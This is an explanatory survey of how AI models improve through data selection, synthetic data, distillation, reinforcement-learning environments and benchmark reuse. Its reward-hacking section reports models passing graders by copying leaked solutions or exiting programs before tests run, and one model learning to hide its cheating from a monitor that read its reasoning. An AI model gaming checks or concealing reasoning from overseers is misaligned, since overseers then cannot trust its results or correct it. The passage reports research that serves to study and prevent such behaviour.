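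Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the model gain, which is the ratio of the two factors. On a logarithmic scale, the data gain is 2.48 and the model gain is 1.31, so data contributed about twice as much. Data selection may also matter less at larger scales. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, but Patel and Han suggest that a large one may benefit from almost anything plausibly useful.

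How much a dataset appears to improve a model also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and court opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText on ten benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile might well have come out ahead on a benchmark of programming or legal questions.

AI systems can also help select the data. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), an automated process designed the filtering strategy for the Darwin-CC dataset. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of Darwin-CC averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks, 1.71 points above models trained on DCLM-Baseline. This gain is much smaller than DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu on MMLU.

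### Text written by models

Developers can only select from text that already exists, so they also use **synthetic data**, which is text written by a model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes between rewriting real web pages, which bases the new text on something a person wrote, and writing new text in the style of a textbook.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of rewriting pages. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 13.8, compared with 13.1 when pages were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia and 15.3 when they were turned into mathematics problems with solutions.

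A bigger rewriter did not help much. With the mathematics format, a rewriter with 27 billion parameters led to a score of 14.8, slightly below the 15.3 from one with 1 billion. Following instructions more closely did not help either. Qwen 3 always produced a problem and a solution, whereas SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text, since 7,619 of 10,000 texts by Qwen 3 began with the same word. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that a rewriter's quality does not predict the quality of its data, and reports that naive approaches can do harm.

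Some of these gains come from making the training text look like the test. In one format, the model turns a page into a table and adds a question and answer about it. Training on this text raised scores by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, which tests short answers to questions about a passage, but lowered them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues caution against mistaking a match in format for better data overall. Mixing in original web text restored much of the lost common-sense performance, and every format they tested did better in a mixture than alone.

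Roberts and colleagues asked how much rewriting is worth paying for. To the usual $6ND$ operations for training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens, they added the cost of generating text. If a share $R$ of the tokens comes from a rewriter with $N_r$ parameters, which has to read each page and write a new one, the total is

$$C=6ND+4N_rRD$$

When a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters produces text for a model with 0.4 billion, producing a token takes almost three times as much compute as training on it. For a model with 22 billion parameters, producing a token takes 5% as much compute as training on it. The best share of rewritten text in the training data therefore rises with the compute budget. Roberts and colleagues estimated it at under 10% for $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs and 32% for $10^{22}$. They then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at the larger budget, and a 32% share gave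 a lower loss than 0, 50 or 100%.

This model predicted text better than its own rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. It remained far behind on code, which the rewriter had trained on much more. A stricter experiment used rewriters of the same size as the new model, trained on the same 5 billion tokens plus only 7 million tokens of outside examples of rewriting. Adding their text still worked better than repeating the original, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Since those examples could have added little outside knowledge, some of the benefit must come from training on the same content in different forms. The gains were smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM-Baseline, so rewriting partly makes up for weaker data selection.

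### Learning from a stronger model

In **distillation**, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes several forms. The student can imitate the teacher's finished answers, its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. With probabilities, training minimises

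$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. An ordinary example only identifies the token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other tokens would have been reasonable.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can improve it substantially. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning produced the biggest improvement in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-tests. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a student model with under a billion parameters to summarise articles. Training on a reasoning model's summaries raised the student's score on a quality checklist by 18.7 points to 75.1, compared with the teacher's 88.6. Training on summaries from a non-reasoning teacher of the same size gave no significant gain.

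Distillation may pass on a habit as much as knowledge. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 3.6 points when its teacher was a copy of itself and 13.8 when its teacher was Olmo-3-7B-Think, a version trained to reason at length. But the students had largely learned to write out their reasoning in a mode meant for direct answers, which improves the score but uses more compute per answer.

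Stronger models do not always produce better reasoning data for training other models. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that data from models with 671 and 235 billion parameters often trained students less well than data from a model with 32 billion. Data from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, often did little to improve a student with 3 billion parameters, perhaps because the student could not follow the reasoning.

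Another way to teach a student model is to have it write its own attempts and have the teacher model correct them token by token, so that the student trains on the kind of text it actually produces. However, *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) finds that students can gain less than their teacher gained from reinforcement learning. If the student never solves a problem, its attempts don't contain the right steps for the teacher to reinforce, and if it is already as good as the teacher, it has little left to learn.

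Distillation is therefore better suited to spreading an ability to cheaper models than to creating it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. The model that surpassed the one that rewrote some of its training text is not really a counterexample, because two-thirds of that text came directly from the web and the rest was based on web pages.

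### Whether new data matters more than new ideas

In 2025 Jack Morris made a much stronger claim for data in an essay reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He ties each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, Transformers from the text of the web, chatbots from human preferences, and reasoning models from verifiers, such as compilers and calculators, that can check an answer. He argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that if nobody had invented AlexNet or the Transformer, another design would probably have learned from the same data. As evidence he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it roughly matched a Transformer trained on the same text.

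That example shows that designs other than the Transformer can work, but it doesn't show that the choice of design hardly matters. The researchers had a Transformer's performance to aim for and needed hundreds of changes to reach it. Morris suggests that the field might have settled for LSTMs, but Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over them at about 77-fold even at 2017 levels of compute. Even if the advantage were much smaller, learning from the web without the Transformer would have taken far more compute.

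The timing is also a problem for Morris's argument, because the web was enormous long before 2017 and compilers are older than the web. In each case the data became valuable when a method could use it. Morris partly grants this when he writes that Transformers "unlocked" training on the internet. Methods also depend on data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which generally sides with Morris, counts the recent success of reinforcement learning as a breakthrough in both methods and data, since it depended on well-pretrained models. Morris's claim that a new source of data tends to set off a period of rapid progress is better supported. His prediction that the next source will be video or robots is still unresolved, and much of the progress since he wrote has come from his fourth source, answers that a program can check.

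Nobody has a reliable figure for data's share of progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but used other people's results to estimate that better data gave a gain of threefold or less. They called this estimate highly uncertain and left it out of their 3,360-fold total. Multiplying that total by 3 to include data would make data's share about 12% on a logarithmic scale. In Patel and Han's experiment the share is about 65%. Much of the difference arises because Gundlach and colleagues count the invention of the Transformer, while Patel and Han start after it. The two studies also use different datasets and tests.

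Neither estimate covers the leading models, whose makers rarely describe their training data. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat how they select data as a trade secret, even when they publish the model. When such a company releases a better model, outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from the training data or the training method. Epoch AI warns that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may have come from better data.

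Even with full access, the division between improvements in models and improvements in data would be partly arbitrary. FineWeb-Edu is a dataset, but its selection depends on ratings by Llama 3 70B, so an improvement in models led to an improvement in data. The division is even less clear for synthetic text and distillation, where the training data is a model's output.

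## How training environments improve models

In a training environment, a model learns from its own attempts instead of from existing text. This suits work such as fixing software or filling in spreadsheets, where checking a result is often easier than writing out every step.

### The parts of an environment

In an early 2026 article for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain described the environments that AI companies buy. One example is a copy of a holiday-rental website, which starts with a set of realistic listings and prices. The model sees the page as structured text and can click on parts of it and type into fields. The task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates, and a grader checks the final answer.

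Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, write an environment as

$$\mathcal{E}=(S,A,T,O,\Omega,Y)$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of permitted actions, and $T$ is the rule for how an action changes the state. $O$ is the set of things the model can observe, $\Omega$ is the rule that turns a state into an observation, and $Y$ is the set of signals the environment returns, such as scores and test results. A task adds a goal, any constraints, a starting state and a check for success.

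Developers can therefore expand training by adding tasks under the same rules, such as one with a different city and dates, or by adding environments with different rules, such as a spreadsheet program. A copied website may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, because setting up another code project takes little work. Zhang and colleagues argue that models need new rules as well as new tasks to learn to cope with unfamiliar settings. Their position paper includes no experiments, but other researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

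Environments are much older than language models. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces their history from toy grids and pole-balancing problems through video games and simulated robots to today's websites and software tools.

### One training step

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, call **group relative policy optimization** (GRPO) the most common reinforcement learning method for language-model agents. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The grader gives attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the method computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

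$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The method then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

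Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Increasing $J$ makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Clipping removes any gain in $J$ from moving $\rho_i$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, which limits how much a single lucky group can change the model. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

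Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt included a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too, and only comparison with many other attempts removes it. In one of Xi and colleagues' environments, training cut the average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2, though they had capped training attempts at 10 turns, which also favours short solutions.

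### Why difficulty matters

If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task, a group of 8 attempts is useful only 15% of the time, compared with 73% for a group of 64 and 92% for a group of 128. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, which the builder can rule out by having another person solve it without help. A very hard but solvable task can become useful later in training, so one interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30%.

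The formula also strongly reinforces rare successes. If only one of 64 attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 7.9, while each failure gets −0.13.

An interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The training signal is still strong at that point, since the average size of the advantages in a large group is about $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.92 at a success rate of 70%, compared with 1 at 50% and 0.28 at 2%. A more likely reason to drop the task is that the model has little left to learn from it, which is why the Olmo team discarded such problems.

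### Grading work that has no single right answer

A program can check a rental listing against a stored answer, but a budgeting app is harder to grade because many different apps would satisfy the request. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used lists of required behaviours, such as a panel opening when the user clicks a button, to train a model to write small web applications. A language model reads the code and judges whether the application meets each requirement.

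The reward comes in stages. An application earns 0 if its format or source code is invalid and 0.1 if the code would fail when run. Otherwise it earns between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it violates and how badly. These stages help GRPO because the imperfect attempts in a group no longer all get the same score. Jin and colleagues also stopped giving every token the same advantage. In a below-average attempt, the code that the grader identifies as causing a fault counts three times as much as the rest.

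The trained model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of applications written by models, rose by 14.4 points to 41.25%, and its score on a second benchmark rose by 4.5 points to 76.2. But the grader infers each application's behaviour from its code, so mistakes in that inference make the training signal less accurate.

Tasks with a definite goal can also have several correct solutions. An agent booking a trip, for example, may look up hotels and flights in either order. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two measures. One compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, and the other compares the final contents of the database with the correct contents. In the paper's tests, equal weights worked best, and either measure alone gave worse results.

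### Who builds environments and what they cost

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. They found that laboratories mainly use environments for reinforcement learning. One start-up employee estimated that requests for reinforcement learning environments were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Laboratories also record successful attempts and train models to imitate them. This method needs only one good attempt per task, so it can work where a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer it.

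Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product such as Slack. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much. The company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to buy.

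Quality control limits how fast the industry can grow. Interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't using a language model to write the tasks. One researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy, AI-written copies of websites. Coding and mathematics came first, but interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and in longer tasks that span several programs.

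The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is a large sum for a new industry but small next to spending on compute. OpenAI alone was expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. By November 2026, Chinese laboratories had also become major customers of American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these companies. That figure covers data services in general, and the sources give no separate amount for environments. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government could use existing law to stop such sales.

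Investors are still funding companies that specialise in building training environments. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported one such round in July. Researchers have also begun to automate this work. In EnvFactory, one AI agent searches the web for real software services to copy, a second writes the code and database, and a third tests the result and sends back error reports until the environment works.

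### Reward hacking during training

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking more often than any other quality of a good environment. For example, a model might look up a published solution, or find the fix in a later version of the project that the builder forgot to remove. A grader that runs the project's tests would give the copied solution full marks.

GRPO makes such a flaw worse because it strongly reinforces whatever earns a rare success. If 63 honest attempts fail and one succeeds by copying, that attempt receives an advantage of 7.9. After enough updates, copying may become the model's usual approach, and the rising reward looks just like progress. The same kind of flaw in a benchmark directly inflates the score.

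*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI trained on programming tasks. The model learned to make programs exit before the tests ran, which the grader counted as a pass. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Fixing the grader is therefore safer than penalising visible signs of cheating.

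Builders usually need many rounds of testing to make a grader robust. Barber and Denain note that models had become less prone to reward hacking by early 2026, but the environments still have serious faults. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the project's recorded history. CMLKevin and Sun are proposing an auditing service, so they benefit if the problem looks large.

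### What carries over to other environments

Even a real improvement may be specific to the environment where the model trained. Xi and colleagues tested this with five text-based environments. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop and clicks on products. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft, in AlfWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves objects around a grid. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, in one environment at a time, then tested each trained model in all five.

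| Trained in | 3B model: gain there | 3B model: average gain elsewhere | 7B model: gain there | 7B model: average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Training carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. The 3B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, yet its score on the hard ones rose from 10.6 to 75.3. In other environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model.

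Some of the transfer makes sense. For example, training the 7B model in SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the important details.

Training in one environment can also make a model worse in another. The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides and WebShop does not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

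A 7B model did well in all five environments after training on a mixture of them, and about equally well after training in them one after another. It mostly kept its earlier skills. For example, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. This is good evidence that one model can learn several environments, but it doesn't show transfer to new ones, because the mixture included every test environment.

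The experiments with two environments are more informative because they leave three unseen environments for testing. In Xi and colleagues' results, the gain on unseen environments averaged about 3.8 points across all 20 ordered pairs, hardly more than the 3.4 points from training on a single environment. Two environments may be too few for a model to learn what different settings have in common, and laboratories train on far more.

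### More environments and more varied harnesses

For EnvFactory, Xu and colleagues built 85 environments containing 842 software tools, in areas such as finance, travel and office work. They trained three small models, first by imitating recorded solutions and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the multi-round part of a tool-use benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.5 to 44.3 after imitation and 48.5 after reinforcement learning. Training on a rival collection of 526 environments had raised the same model's score to only 40.8, so the number of environments matters less than what is in them. But the 8-billion-parameter model's score on simulated customer service for a telephone company fell from 21.9 to 13.2.

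Xu and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores rose with each addition, but more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if each new environment helped equally. Diminishing returns are plausible, because later environments may resemble earlier ones, but showing them would require adding environments in equal steps and testing several random subsets of each size.

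Developers can also vary the harness while keeping the tasks the same. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the format of the replies, the handling of earlier text and the prescribed order of work. They made three versions of each part, which allows $3^5=243$ combinations. In one version, for example, they gave the tools meaningless names and added useless tools as distractions.

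Training on every harness would leave little of a fixed budget for each, so Bai and colleagues chose a balanced subset in which every pair of versions from different parts appears equally often. Any two parts, with three versions each, have nine such pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A standard bound also requires at least $1+5\times(3-1)=11$ harnesses to balance five parts at once, so they used 18, the smallest multiple of nine that meets this bound.

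With GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on one harness averaged 29.8 across three benchmarks and several unfamiliar harnesses. Training on the 18 harnesses raised this to 39.0. Most of the unfamiliar harnesses were new combinations of familiar parts, so the test was fairly easy. But the gain was almost as large on Claude Code, a commercial harness from outside the set, where the average rose from 28.6 to 37.2. On one of the benchmarks, a larger model scored almost as well on the original harness after varied training (59.6) as after training on that harness alone (59.8).

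Training on all 243 harness combinations with the same budget worked worse than training on the 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. With 300 steps of 16 tasks each, each combination would have come up only about 20 times, compared with about 270 for each of the 18. These results support part of Zhang and colleagues' position, because new tools and new forms of reply change the rules of interaction. They also show that variety helps only if the model gets enough practice with each variation.

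### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Since reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes, researchers disagree about whether it can create new abilities or just makes existing ones more reliable. A common test uses **pass@k**, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $q_i$ on each attempt, the expected value over $n$ problems is

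$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose a base model solves 80% of problems one time in twenty and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 4%, but its pass@128 is almost 80%. If the trained model solves 60% of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 54%, but pass@128 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

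*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models solved more when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at choosing solutions they could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let models solve problems they could not solve before.

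*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems with random rewards, and the model still made much of the improvement that correct rewards produced. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. Other model families gained little or nothing from the same training, so the finding may be more about Qwen than about reinforcement learning.

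Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original model was weakest. The two results are compatible because Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

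In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tightly controlled what a model knew beforehand by inventing operations on strings of letters, giving them meaningless names and teaching the model each one. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, and the model became able to solve problems that combined more. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the two-operation problems did not have this effect. Through reinforcement learning, the model had learned how to combine operations, which it could hardly have picked up from the individual operations alone, though it needed to know those first.

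The 2026 studies of environments provide some evidence on the question, though they were not designed to settle it. When Xu and colleagues skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.4 instead of 48.5 on the tool-use benchmark, and the 8-billion-parameter model got worse at customer service. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works best on behaviour that the model has already learned. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on hard TextCraft tasks rose from 2.3 to 49.4 after training only on easy ones. The gain is large, but an average score doesn't show whether the original model could have solved the same tasks with a few hundred attempts.

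Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reinforce. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the original problem 59% of the time. It could already do each step occasionally, but it was unlikely to produce the full solution in any realistic number of attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found evidence for this account in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small models and controlling everything they had learned. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve in many attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement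 and the training tasks were slightly beyond what the models could already do reliably.

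## Whether results survive the reuse of a public test set

A researcher who changes a model or its training data usually checks the gain on a public test set. The holdout method requires that the model be independent of the test data, but thousands of researchers use the same test set and decide what to try next after seeing their scores. After ten years of this, the leading models might suit the photographs in ImageNet's test set better than they suit photographs in general. This is called **adaptive overfitting**, and it can happen even if no test example enters the training data.

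### How far reuse could distort scores

Suppose researchers choose $k$ models before seeing any scores on a test set of $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error of every one of these models lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its expected error. The best of many models still owes something to luck. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with a cartoon about testing jelly beans of many colours for a link with acne until one colour seems to have it. The bound allows for such luck, and $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, so testing a million models instead of a thousand widens the margin by less than 30%.

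The bound no longer holds if researchers choose each model in the light of earlier scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the error can then be of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$. For example, suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%. The competitor reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, so that all the sets are now slightly better than chance on this test, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 60%, although it would score 50% on new questions. For 1,000 models chosen in advance, the margin would have been only 2.3 points. Few researchers would do this on purpose, but keeping only what raises the test score could have a similar but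 milder effect.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and reused the original labelling instructions. When they tested a decade's worth of models on the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equalled about five years of progress.

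The rise in a model's measured error $\hat R$ has three possible sources:

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})+(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})+(R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{old}})$$

The first term is luck in drawing the new images, which could explain about one point of the drop on ImageNet. The second is a difference in difficulty between the two collections, and the third is adaptive overfitting to the old one. The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback from the old test. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

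These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a model near 100% has little accuracy to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's nearly doubled. The models' ranking is better evidence. Large differences in overfitting would have changed it, but it stayed almost the same. On ImageNet, the original leader came third and the original fourth-place model came first, but most models moved by a few places at most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores.

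Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test because it splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition and their private scores only after it ends. The two parts are usually equally difficult, so a gap between the scores points to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the private scores rose almost in step with the public ones. Among the top tenth of submissions to the four most popular competitions, the gap was at most about one point, even though one competition had 35,000 submissions.

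The larger gaps elsewhere probably had other causes. One competition hadn't split its data properly, another had a public test set of only 90 examples, and a third had data from only seven people. But a finer statistical analysis showed more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so there was probably some overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting to a reused test set. MMLU meets this minimum with 14,042 questions, but SWE-bench has 2,294 problems and AIME'24 has 30. If 100 models each had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, the best would score about 73%. The reassuring results from Kaggle therefore don't extend to the small tests on which researchers often compare language models.

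### The same designs on a very different dataset

Recht and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet's own training photographs, so their result leaves open whether those models' designs suit little besides ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built ImageNot, a dataset with as many categories and training images as ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways. Its 1,000 categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", do not occur in ImageNet. A program picked images from the web by comparing their captions with each category's definition, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

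In the current version of the study, Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine influential designs from scratch on this dataset, from AlexNet to Transformers for images. Accuracy was far lower than on ImageNet: about 40% instead of 57% for AlexNet, and about 60% instead of 85% for the best design. But the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the best scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on each. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect and could have kept tuning until it appeared, so they gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules beforehand.

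The list is short and favours designs that became popular, so a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to be included. The experiment is still strong evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced designs that learn better from images in general.

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably rank models, but that the scores don't carry over even to similar data. On this view, ImageNet is good evidence that one design is better than another, but not that the better one recognises 85% of photographs. This also affects how to build a benchmark. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect a single label for each example. Collecting several would make each example's label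 more accurate, but the same effort would cover fewer examples.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers mostly test similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and counted two as agreeing on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. If two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made their mistakes independently, they would agree with probability

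$$\mu_1\mu_2+(1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

For these models that averages 0.62, but the measured agreement averaged 0.85. Chance affects the scores of similar models in largely the same way, so testing 1,000 of them gives far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to fit the test set by accident. By a standard calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still be 95% sure that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Both figures apply to models chosen in advance. The corresponding result for models chosen in response to earlier test scores depends on a condition about every model that a researcher might have tried, which is hard to check.

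Avrim Blum and Hardt instead point out that researchers usually build on a model only if it beats the best one so far. They therefore learn almost nothing about the test set from a failed attempt. The trick with random answers wouldn't work under this rule, because it depends on knowing whether each poor submission scored just above or below 50%. Having many categories probably helps too, since ruling out one of 1,000 labels barely narrows down the right one. Mania and colleagues expect that the full explanation combines several of these factors.

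AI agents may work differently from researchers, since an agent can record the exact score of every failed run and use it later. Prime Intellect's agents carried out about 10,000 runs in the speedrun's optimizer track. But the speedrun measures loss on more than 10 million tokens, so luck affects the result much less than it would on a test with 30 questions. Mania and colleagues also found that large automated searches on CIFAR-10 produced models that were very similar to one another.

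### Combining rankings over many tasks

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable, for two main reasons. First, evaluators don't know what these models trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it trained more on similar questions. Fine-tuning every model on the same task before comparing them can correct for this. Second, a language model can attempt almost any task, so benchmarks have to combine rankings on many tasks into one.

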